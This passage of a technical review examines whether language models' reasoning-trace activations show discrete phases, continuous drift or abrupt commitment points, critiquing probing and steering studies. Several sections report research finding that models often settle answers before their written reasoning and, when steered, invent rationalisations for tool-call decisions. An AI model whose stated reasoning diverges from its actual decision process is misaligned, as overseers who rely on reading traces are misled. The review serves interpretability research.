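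A mode should also persist after the steering stops. This is hard to test because the model's own output becomes part of its input. Once steering has made it write "Wait, let me check", it will probably go on to check even if it has no checking mode. An experimenter would have to steer the model while it reads a fixed text, stop steering, and then see whether the later activations stay changed for longer than ordinary memory of the text can explain.

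### Clusters that count the steps

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim to find distinct functional stages by clustering. They studied three ordinary chat models (Gemma 2B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen2.5-7B) on mathematics, common-sense and factual questions. They split each answer at explicit markers such as "Step 1:", took the final layer's activations and reduced them to 128 dimensions. If the rows of $X_t$ are the token activations in step $t$, they computed

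$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^\top X_t$$

and described step $t$ by the 64 largest eigenvalues of $G_t$, which measure how much the tokens so far extend in the main directions. K-means then sorted the steps into five clusters, and a Markov chain described the moves between them.

The clusters formed separate groups in two-dimensional plots. Yu and colleagues gave them names such as "Problem Framing" and "Answer Synthesis", and took the pattern of transitions as evidence of "meaningful reasoning phases, rather than arbitrary or noisy transitions".

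But this description of a step is almost a measure of the step's position in the trace. Each step adds a matrix that can only raise the eigenvalues or leave them unchanged. The eigenvalues sum to the total squared length of all the token vectors so far, so their sum grows roughly with the amount of text, whatever the text is about. K-means will divide this growth into early, middle and late parts. If the cluster centres grow in the same way, a trace can never return to a cluster it has left, so two checking steps at different points in a trace could easily be counted as different states.

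The average step number in each cluster strongly suggests that this happened. For Llama, in order of position, the averages were:

| Questions | Earliest cluster | Next | Next | Next | Latest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

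If the clusters mostly reflect step number, they would naturally fall at the same places in social and arithmetic reasoning, to within about a tenth of a step. Functional stages would be very unlikely to match that closely across such different tasks.

The names don't fit a functional account very well either. On SocialIQA, "Answer Synthesis" comes third and "Scenario Description" fourth, so the typical answer would reach its conclusion before describing the scenario.

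Yu and colleagues tested the Markov chain by generating artificial sequences from it. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the clusters appeared in the same order as in real answers. A chain fitted to clusters that tracked only position in the answer would also pass this test. The study shows that activations change regularly with position, but it gives no evidence of stages beyond that.

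### Phases fixed in advance

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, define phases by position openly. They divide a trace into steps at markers such as "Step 2" or "Next", choose a number of phases $K$ equal to the most common number of steps, and assign step $j$ of a trace with $L$ steps to phase

$$b = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right).$$

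With five phases, a ten-step trace has two steps in each phase, and a three-step trace has one step in each of phases 1, 3 and 5. Any text with several steps has phases in this sense, even a list of unrelated sentences. The definition makes traces of different lengths comparable, but it doesn't establish whether the model does anything different in phase 2 than in phase 3.

They wanted to predict which attempts at a problem will succeed. They first showed that earlier probes owed much of their success to information about the question. A probe that read activations 15% of the way through a trace predicted correct answers to new mathematics and logic problems with average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72. When it had to rank several attempts at the *same* question, its averages fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, because it had mostly learned which questions were easy.

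He and colleagues therefore sampled 32 attempts per question and, for each phase, trained a direction to score successful attempts above failed ones. For the distilled Llama, the resulting scores ranked attempts at the same question with an AUROC of 0.75 on GSM8K, 0.87 on MATH-500 and 0.94 on a logic task from Big-Bench Hard (BBH). Most competing probes did worse.

These scores use only the last phase's direction, which separated success from failure best. The competing probes were also trained on one attempt per question rather than paired attempts. No comparison uses the pairing without the phases, so the pairing could explain the whole improvement.

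He and colleagues also checked how well phases organise the activations. Grouping by absolute step number gave an average NMI of 0.36, and grouping by phase gave 0.53, though they don't report how they computed the score. The phase score comes from comparing traces within a question, while the step-number score pools different questions, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the phases. Steady drift would make position-based groups look well organised in any case.

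In the steering experiment, they pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, towards success. They used each phase's direction either in that phase alone or in turn along the whole trace. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Steering | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BBH logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 42.0 | 74.6 |
| Phase 1 only | 83.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 |
| Phase 2 only | 82.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
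| Phase 3 only | 80.0 | 42.0 | 69.3 |
| Phase 4 only | 79.3 | 42.7 | 76.0 |
| Phase 5 only | 79.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| Every phase in turn | 84.6 | 47.3 | 76.0 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 150, 150 and 75 questions. If those sizes are right, steering every phase corrected 12 wrong answers and made 4 right answers wrong on GSM8K, and corrected 11 and made 3 wrong on MATH-500. Taken together, these two results are unlikely to be due to chance. On the logic task, steering corrected 11 answers and made 10 wrong, which is no real improvement.

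Nearly all of the benefit comes from phase 1. Adding the directions for the other four phases produced two more correct answers on GSM8K and none on the other benchmarks. He and colleagues suggest that this is because early steering has more of the trace left to influence. That explanation is plausible and doesn't require discrete phases. They also steer at the final layer, where steering can only change the words the model writes, as in the transplantation experiment.

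If the phases differed, each direction should work best in its own phase. An experimenter could test this by swapping the directions for phases 1 and 2, with random directions of the same size as a control. He et al. report neither comparison, so a single direction for success, applied early, might work as well as a separate direction for each phase.

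## Evidence of continuous change along the trace

To show that activations drift, researchers have to find something in them that changes gradually and in a consistent direction as the trace grows. Failing to find phases is not enough. Researchers have looked mainly at how easily a classifier can decode the correct answer and at how far through its reasoning the model appears to be.

### The answer becomes easier to decode

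*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim of continuous change. It argues that activations undergo a "significant continuous distributional shift" while a model reasons, and that this shift does not occur in tasks that need little reasoning.

They studied seven 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from the base model to versions trained to reason by distillation or reinforcement learning. The models worked on four kinds of question:

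- ZebraPuzzle, which asks who lives in which house, given a list of clues
- MuseD, which requires chains of 3 to 25 deductions from premises such as "All S are Q"
- MATH, where the model judges candidate answers to competition problems
- HaluEval, a set of factual questions that serves as the control

Each question has a small set of possible answers, such as whether Alice lives in house 1, so a classifier can be trained to predict the right one. Zhang and colleagues cut a trace at some point, appended special tokens naming the item being asked about, and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token. They trained the classifier together with a small adjustment to the model's token embeddings and left the rest of the model unchanged. Repeating this at later cuts gave a curve of the classifier's accuracy along the trace. Memory limits restricted them to the first 5,120 tokens.

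A classifier with trainable parts might solve the problems by itself, so they also tried the procedure on a network with random weights. It did little better than guessing on most tasks. An exception, which they don't discuss, is the multiple-choice version of MuseD, where the random network reached 35% to 57% accuracy and guessing would get 25%.

Before the base model wrote anything, the classifier was right on about 65% of the true-or-false MATH questions, where guessing gets 50%. Further training changed this starting accuracy little. On the true-or-false zebra puzzles, the largest gain over the base model was 2 to 5 points for the classifier and 25 to 30 points for the written answers. The gains from training therefore appeared mostly during the trace.

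On ZebraPuzzle and MATH, the classifier's accuracy rose along the trace and ended highest in the distilled models. On HaluEval it hardly changed. On MuseD it generally fell, most of all in the strong reasoning models. Accuracy on the true-or-false version of MuseD started between 92% and 100% in the base model, so it had little room to rise. Still, the fall means that the shift doesn't always bring the activations closer to the answer.

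Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the classifier's confidence in the right answer predicts whether the model will give that answer. The table shows AUROCs (0.5 is chance) for the instruction-tuned model and the model distilled from R1.

| True-or-false task | Instruct, before the trace | Instruct, after | Distilled, before the trace | Distilled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD (hardest level) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
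| ZebraPuzzle (hardest level) | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

So the model doesn't simply write out an answer it had from the start. But some of the link after the trace is unsurprising, because a trace that has reached the right answer usually states it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned model a row of dots as long as its usual trace, repeated copies of the question, or a trace about an unrelated problem. None of these improved the classifier's accuracy. When they gave it a trace that another model had written, its curve looked more like the other model's than like its own usual curve. They conclude that the shift comes much more from the meaning of the text than from extra computation or differences in the weights.

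The experiment supports that conclusion well, but it also limits the case for drift. If the activations mostly follow the text, they could change gradually or abruptly, as belief states do. Either kind of change would then reveal little about the model's processing that a careful reader couldn't learn from the trace.

### Ten switches that average to a straight line

The curves are also smoother than the curve for any single trace could be. Each point is the share of test problems that the classifier gets right, whereas for one problem at one cut, the classifier is either right or wrong.

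Suppose there are ten traces of eleven sentences each. In every trace, some quantity is 0 at first and switches to 1 at a single moment. The first trace switches after sentence 1, the second after sentence 2, and so on up to the tenth. Here are three of the traces and the average of all ten:

| Sentence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace that switches after sentence 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
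| Trace that switches after sentence 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace that switches after sentence 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average of the ten switching traces rises by 0.1 per sentence, although each trace is always at either 0 or 1. Ten traces that each climbed by 0.1 per sentence would have the same average. A smooth average therefore can't rule out phases, just as the averaged ramps of parietal neurons couldn't rule out steps. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves for trends with linear regression and a rank correlation, and the average of the switching traces would get a perfect score on both.

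The spread between traces would distinguish the two cases. At sentence 6, five of the switching traces are at 0 and five are at 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5. The climbing traces are all at 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0. Zhang and colleagues could check this by plotting the classifier's score for every trace halfway through. Raw scores would be better than probabilities here, for the same reason as in the misinformation study.

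They compare the classifier's confidence before and after each individual trace. The two are only weakly correlated, at between 0.01 and 0.32 on the reasoning tasks, which they interpret as a fundamental reshaping of the activations. That may be right, but one jump, several jumps or a gradual change could all produce the same weak correlation.

Switches could realistically come at different times in different traces. *DyCon* (2026), a paper on controlling how much models reason, used a language model to find the first step of each trace at which the correct answer appears. The median position was 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, with wide variation between traces. If activations switched abruptly when the correct answer first appeared, their average across traces would still rise slowly.

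Rescaling traces to a common length can blur a switch even if it always occurs at the same sentence. For example, if every trace switches at sentence 20 and the traces have between 40 and 200 sentences, the switches will fall between 10% and 50% of the way through the rescaled traces.

This blurring affects one of the clearest comparisons of correct and incorrect traces. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the activation at each layer $l$ moves between neighbouring tokens:

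$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t, l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert.$$

The researchers rescaled the traces to a common length, then averaged the correct and incorrect ones separately. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, activations moved further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. This gap was concentrated near the end of the trace and spread over many of the higher layers. The gap was small in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The two models differ in size and family as well as training, but in later tests the gap was also larger in five reasoning models than in two other models. It was larger for subjects such as mathematics and physics than for history or law.

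Trace length doesn't fully explain the gap. Furuya and Tanimura combined the movements into one score per trace, giving more weight to layers that change the activation most. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, this score still predicted correctness among traces of similar length.

Correct and incorrect traces seem to differ most towards the end, which fits the finding by He and colleagues that activations late in a trace best separate success from failure. But the two groups could separate gradually, or through one abrupt event, such as settling on an answer, that comes at slightly different late points in different traces. The measure also ignores direction, so an activation that hops back and forth between two points can move as far per token as one that travels steadily in a straight line.

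### Reading progress from the activations

The best evidence for drift in single traces comes from readouts of progress. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two models distilled from R1, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model at the centre of the dispute about phases. They labelled token $j$ of a trace with $N$ tokens by its relative position, $j/N$, and fitted a linear readout to the final layer's activations:

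$$\hat p_j = \theta^\top h_j.$$

For each model and benchmark, the data were five responses to each of 30 mathematics problems, with some problems held out for testing. The readout predicted relative position in traces from the held-out problems with low error, and a small nonlinear network did no better. A recurrent network, which can also use earlier activations, did better than the readout.

Since the readout is linear, the activations must contain something that changes fairly consistently from the start of a trace to its end. This change need not be gradual, because the regression selects whichever combination of directions rises most steadily. Suppose a trace had three phases of equal length and the activations stayed fixed within each. The best readout would take only three values, yet it would still explain 89% of the variance in position, the same share that three regimes explained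 for the straight line.

Distinguishing sudden steps from gradual change requires looking at the raw predictions. Eisenstadt and colleagues do plot single traces, but they emphasise smoothed predictions, in which each value is a weighted average of the newest prediction and the earlier ones. If the newest prediction had a weight of 10%, the smoothed values would take 7 tokens to reflect half of a sudden jump and 22 tokens to reflect about 90% of it. The recurrent network's predictions are smooth too, but this may be because its training target was a straight line.

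Predicted progress can fall partway through a trace. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved a counting problem and then, at token 665, began solving it again by another method, and the predicted progress dropped clearly at that point. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that such drops often coincide with the model checking its work.

A token count never drops, so the readout must depend at least partly on the content of the trace. The drop is also hard to reconcile with steady drift in one direction. It could mark the start of a checking phase, but a continuous estimate of progress should also fall when the model starts again. Comparing the activations after the drop with those from the first attempt at the same predicted progress could distinguish these explanations. If the second attempt follows the same path as the first, a separate checking phase isn't needed to explain the drop.

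Predicted progress also varies with wording, on average falling at tokens such as "again", "hmm" and "wait" and rising at "right", "so" and "okay".

### How much of the progress signal is a token count

Eisenstadt and colleagues compared their readout with more complex ones but not with a count of the tokens generated so far. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) made that comparison in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They collected traces from three small reasoning models on about 25,000 mathematics questions, divided each trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear classifiers to predict which part a token came from.

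The classifiers were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and missed by one or two parts on average. Yet their average predictions follow the ideal diagonal closely, so here too the averages look much more orderly than the individual predictions. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues include single traces, but their main curves average traces rescaled to the same length.

On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which the training data excluded, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. A readout that relies partly on token count would likely fail this way, because it would have learned to treat a very high count as a sign that the end is near, even in the middle of a much longer trace.

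The direct comparison used new traces from mathematics benchmarks. The simple baseline divides the number of tokens so far by the average trace length for that benchmark. The table gives the average error in percentage points of progress.

| Model and traces | Best classifier | Token count and average length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, up to 16,000 tokens | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer | 32.0 | 31.7 |
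| Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer | 13.7 | 36.7 |

On traces of ordinary length, the activations outperform the token count by only 3 to 5 points, and the comparison slightly favours the activations because it uses the best of six classifiers. The advantage is much larger for the Qwen models on long traces, but there were only 30 to 40 long traces per model. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues are suitably careful, describing their result as evidence about position in the trace more than about progress towards a solution.

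They also checked whether a partial trace has a definite amount of progress, since a model that samples its words could finish soon or continue for pages. They had each model complete 3,000 partial traces, eight times each. The progress implied by the eight completions differed from their average by only 3 to 7 points. So the text so far largely determines how much is left, and most of the classifiers' error must have another cause.

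Drift in position is therefore well supported, but any system that tracks how much it has written would show it. This drift is also compatible with discrete phases, since activations could still change abruptly along other directions.

### Pushing progress forward

Eisenstadt and colleagues tested whether the progress direction affects the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activation at each token:

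$$h_\alpha = h + \alpha\theta.$$

Larger values of $\alpha$ made the traces shorter. In one setting, the distilled Llama's average fell from about 500 tokens to under 350. Shorter traces helped mostly because the models finished before the token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the distilled Qwen solved 100 of 420 MATH-500 problems, up from 36 without the intervention. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it solved 284, up from 278, while the distilled Llama solved 102, down from 112.

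They take this as evidence that the direction is an active control signal. But the steady shortening is an average over many traces. Like other averaged dose-response curves, it is consistent with an abrupt switch as well as a continuous variable.

A simpler explanation is that the vector changes word choice. Eisenstadt and colleagues add it after the last attention layer, so it can only alter the odds for the next token. It might make "so" more likely and "wait" less likely, and the model would then continue from more decisive text. They compare the intervention with prompting the model to be brief and with choosing the shortest of five answers, but not with adding a random vector of the same size.

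### Values that separate just before the model uses them

Some changes along a trace are temporary, so they are neither phases nor steady drift. *Emergent Manifold Separability During Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Polo, Chun and Chung, 2026) found that the activations for different values of an intermediate result become easy to separate just before the model writes the result, and that this separation fades soon afterwards.

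One experiment tested Ministral 3 8B Reasoning on nested logical expressions with up to 31 operations, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The model had to follow a fixed format, writing a header, a logic line and a result line for each operation. It solved 98% of the largest expressions this way, but only about 60% when it had to answer immediately.

The fixed format let them compare the same point of the reasoning across 256 problems. They recorded the activation at the end of a marker such as "Result:", just before the answer appears in the text. Then they split the problems into those where the operation's value is true and those where it is false, and measured how separable the two groups are. If $N^*$ is the number of dimensions at which a random projection still separates the groups half of the time, the *manifold capacity* is

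$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the steering strength above.) Groups that separate in 10 random dimensions have a capacity of 0.2, and groups that need 40 have 0.05. Unlike the accuracy of a trained classifier, capacity is high only if the difference between the groups is large compared with other variation.

At layer 20 of 32, the capacity for an operation's value rose sharply as the model worked on that operation and peaked just before the result. It then fell to near its baseline as the model moved on. When a later operation needed the value as an input, the capacity rose again, though less than the first time. This second rise remained when Polo and colleagues had the model replace its whole logic line with asterisks, which tested whether the rise came from the model copying the value into that line.

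A trained classifier, however, could still recover the value with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Polo and colleagues conclude that the information stays available but the model moves it to make room for the next computation. Capacity could also have fallen because the next operation added new variation to the activations, which would make the old value harder to separate even if its own component had not changed.

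Attention seems to restore the value when it is needed. An earlier operation's capacity was higher when the model attended to it more strongly (correlation 0.72).

The timing of this pulse is more reliable than the timing in a curve over rescaled traces, because Polo and colleagues aligned the problems at markers in the text. They chose the markers without looking at the activations, which avoids the false jumps that come from aligning data at inferred switches. However, capacity describes a set of problems, so the result doesn't show how abruptly the activations change in a single trace. The format also forces a repeating cycle on the text, and traces in ordinary language may not have such regular pulses.

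A pulse is too short to be a phase, and it belongs to one value rather than to the model's general way of working. It also doesn't move the activations steadily along the trace. The model repeats the same cycle for every operation, and the activations vary along only about ten dimensions throughout. At any moment, only the current operation and its inputs are easy to separate, so averaging the capacity over all 31 operations would give a nearly flat line and hide the pulses.

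## The switch from thinking to answering, and the point of decision

An abrupt change in a model's activations is most plausible when the model stops thinking and begins its final answer, or when it settles on what that answer will be. The end of thinking is easy to locate because a special token marks it, but the decision has no marker and could come long before the trace ends or even before its first word.

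### A sharp change at the end of thinking

R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes its reasoning trace between two special tokens and its answer after the second one. A case study of this model compared activations in the two sections. Its researchers sampled one response to each of 100 GSM8K problems, and did the same for 100 questions from each of several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. At every layer $l$, they averaged the activations of the thinking tokens and those of the answer tokens, and took the difference:

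$$\delta^l = \mu^l_{\text{answer}} - \mu^l_{\text{thinking}}.$$

They then measured how far each token's activation lies along this direction. The two kinds of token separate clearly from about layer 5 onwards, and the gap grows in later layers.

Steady drift would also produce such a gap, so the timing of the change is more informative. For the mathematical questions, the researchers aligned the responses at the end-of-thinking token and averaged the measurements at each distance from it. The average jumps from negative to positive at the boundary in all three layers they plotted. With drift alone, the last thinking tokens and the first answer tokens would score almost the same.

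The alignment point comes from the text, so the jump isn't an artefact of aligning the responses at an inferred switch. If the average rises by two units between neighbouring tokens, the individual responses must rise by two units there on average.

So at least one abrupt and lasting change occurs in the model where Gupta and Kumar failed to recover phases. But the evidence comes from fairly short responses, because the researchers stopped generation at 500 tokens for GSM8K and 1,025 for MMLU, and only responses that had finished thinking by then could contribute an answer.

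### How much the marker and the style explain

The jump could reflect a change of style, since thinking is exploratory and answers are polished. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models' confidence in their own tokens is 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the thinking. This difference should appear in late-layer activations, which are close to next-token predictions.

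The first of the case study's two relevant controls deals with word frequency. For each token that occurs in both sections, the researchers calculated its average activation in each section and subtracted the midpoint of the two averages. The recomputed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original, so the same token has different activations in the two sections.

The second control deals with position. This model sometimes leaves its thinking section empty and answers immediately, and the researchers prompted it to do so. The similarity was still 0.86 even though the answer tokens came at the start of the response, so position can't explain most of the difference.

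The direction might still only record that the end-of-thinking token has appeared, since every answer token can attend to it, or it might represent the style of the surrounding text, which changes at the same place. An experimenter could test these two remaining explanations by putting the same text in the thinking and answer sections and comparing the activations. If the activations still differ along this direction, the end-of-thinking token is responsible, and otherwise the shift comes from the change in style.

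Evidence about the marker is mixed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied the same distilled Llama and found that answer tokens attend substantially to the reasoning but barely to the special tokens around it. They concluded that these special tokens mostly act as dividers and don't store information. But *SyncThink* (2026) reports that attention shifts towards the boundary tokens in deeper layers. Low average attention wouldn't rule out a marker effect, because a single attention head could be enough to convey that thinking is over.

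The thinking setting doesn't completely determine a model's response style. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models such as Qwen3 still show some reasoning behaviour when thinking is switched off.

### A boundary without a single switch

The researchers in the case study also looked for a component that causes the shift. They gave the model the same question with a normal thinking section and with an empty one, and swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between the two runs. For short prompts, a single head in layer 2 accounted for almost all of the shift. It attended to the blank line after the end-of-thinking token if there was one, and otherwise to the first token of the prompt. The head behaved like a switch on these prompts, but the effect disappeared on longer ones.

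The researchers had no more success finding a single direction that works as a switch. They moved thinking text into the answer section and answer text into the thinking section, and measured how much less probable each became. Adding the direction at one layer reversed at most about 40% of this drop when steering towards thinking, and about 10% when steering towards answering. Steering at layers 15 to 19 together seemed more reliable, but they judged this only from examples.

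*The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a more successful intervention for a related task, making a model stop thinking. It steers the model along a direction built from the point where the model's answer settles during mathematical reasoning. The paper treats when to stop as a separate problem and bases the timing on when the model can already answer.

The switch from thinking to answering in the distilled Llama is therefore best described as a change of mode that coincides with a special token and probably involves many components. This switch is weak evidence for phases within the thinking section, because no special token separates planning from checking there.

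### A decision before the first thought

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a reasoning model decides before or after it thinks. The decision was whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of tool-use questions, When2Call and BFCL. They trained linear probes at nine points, from just before the thinking to just after it, to predict the model's choice.

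Before the model had written anything, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The scores dropped at about 5% of the way through the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The first prediction matched the prediction at the end of thinking more than 80% of the time. A tool call is the right choice in about 57% of When2Call questions, so two independent predictions that each chose a tool call at that rate would agree about 51% of the time.

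The early probe may detect something weaker than a decision. Some When2Call questions come with no tools, and a probe could learn to recognise those questions. The activation before thinking is also the same every time the model receives the same prompt, apart from numerical noise. If the model calls a tool in 60% of attempts, that activation can contain the tendency but can't determine which attempts will include a call. Repeated attempts at each prompt would show how much the outcome still depends on the thinking.

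Part of the early drop could come from the measurement rather than from the model reopening the question, because the probe always reads the same template token before thinking but may read any word during the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Its probes predicted the final answer barely better than chance from one token's activation, but worked well when they pooled all the tokens so far. But varied wording can't easily explain why the tool-use probes recovered later in the trace, where the words also vary.

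### What steering the decision shows

Esakkiraja and colleagues then took the average difference between tool and no-tool activations just before the model began thinking, and added or subtracted multiples of it. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 test questions.

| Model and benchmark | Steering away from a tool call (%) | Steering towards a tool call (%) |
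|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, thinking off | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, thinking off | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation sizes, changed no decisions. The direction therefore has a specific effect on tool use, although it mostly failed to change GLM's decisions on When2Call.

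The experiment doesn't establish that an early decision causes the later action, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote. The vector might have affected the final choice directly, or gradually through the words of the trace. Its effect was weaker with thinking off, which fits the second possibility. A cleaner test would apply the vector only before thinking begins.

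The same problem affects their finding that models rationalise the changed decisions. In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. The normal model explains that it can't play the song, while the steered model generates reasons to set the volume to 100 and then does so. Two language models judged the steered traces. They agreed on 58 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen call a tool, and labelled 53 of them as containing invented facts or intentions. The model might have made the decision first and then justified it in the trace, but the vector could also have biased the trace, which then led to the decision.

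### Sudden steps and gradual climbs

Unlike this study of tool calls, studies of answers have followed commitment through the whole trace. The shape of the average curve depends on the questions. Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer early on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, but the accuracy of their predictions rose gradually on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In a model that also takes images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that average confidence in the eventual answer grew at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. These averages can't show whether commitment in a single trace jumps or rises gradually.

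In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) examined individual traces from three reasoning models. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence in the first token of that answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most confidence values were close to either the value before any reasoning or the value after all of it.

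Two peaks like these could arise without a jump, as with the belief scores in the misinformation study. If the log-odds of an answer rose from −8 to 8 in 80 equal steps, most confidence values would still be below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the two largest rises in confidence would be about equal, at five percentage points each. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is much better evidence of a sudden step than the two peaks are.

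Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the *commitment boundary*. It came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. They also trained probes on activations from several recent sentences to detect when the model had reached its final answer. On new MATH-500 traces, the gpt-oss-20b probe detected the boundary within two sentences 92% of the time, compared with 62% for the Gemma probe.

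These results favour steps in the traces they cover. Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where confidence in the right answer rose by less than 0.5. They also acknowledge that forcing an answer may make the model settle on one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. A jump in confidence also need not reflect a change in how the model processes the problem. For example, in the invented trace for 17 × 24, forced answers would probably change from 398 to 408 as soon as the text stated the corrected sum.

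In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) let the model continue 50 times from each step of a trace and counted how often it reached the original final answer. This measure doesn't force an early answer. They called a rise in that frequency sudden if a single step accounted for at least half of it. When Qwen3-1.7B gave a wrong answer in thinking mode, the rise was gradual in 59% of cases and sudden in 24%. In another 12%, that answer was likely from the start. With thinking off, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones.

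A gradual climb by this definition can still consist of several smaller jumps. Du and colleagues modelled each trace as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps, then tested the stretches for hidden trends. About 11% to 15% of the stretches had a significant trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They estimated that at most 13% of traces contained a ramp. So most of the movement probably comes in jumps, but a trace may have several of them. Their method also has the familiar weakness of mistaking short ramps for jumps. On simulated ramps five steps long, it reported a jump 81% of the time.

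Forcing an early answer tests what the model would say at that point, while sampling full continuations estimates how likely it is to end up correct. Before writing anything about 17 × 24, a model might guess wrongly if forced to answer, yet reach 408 in nearly every full attempt. Its forced answer would become correct partway through the trace, while the share of continuations ending at 408 would stay close to 1 throughout. Du and colleagues found that, in thinking mode, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step.

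A model's commitment to an answer can also reverse. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had models finish their reasoning from successive points in a trace, and found that the answers often fluctuated strongly when the model struggled and eventually got the problem wrong.

### Decisions and stages in the text

If commitment marked the start of a new phase, the text should change function at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing large shifts in their probe's prediction with steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. These steps were about twice as common in R1's MMLU-Redux traces when the probe was not highly confident throughout, so they are somewhat related to uncertainty.

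The timing of reconsideration relative to the shifts was inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, reconsideration tended to come before the shifts. The results also varied with the length of the window and how large a change had to be to count as a shift.

Reasoning models often keep writing what looks like checking after the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems to find out which parts still affected the answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the commitment boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The later checks therefore had little influence on the answer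 in most runs, though they might have served some other purpose.

A decision variable can therefore change or stay constant regardless of which stage a reader would assign to the text. In a geometry example from Du and colleagues, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first time, it proposes rechecking the set-up, and its chance of reaching the eventual answer doesn't change. The second time, it checks the coordinates of one point and finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.
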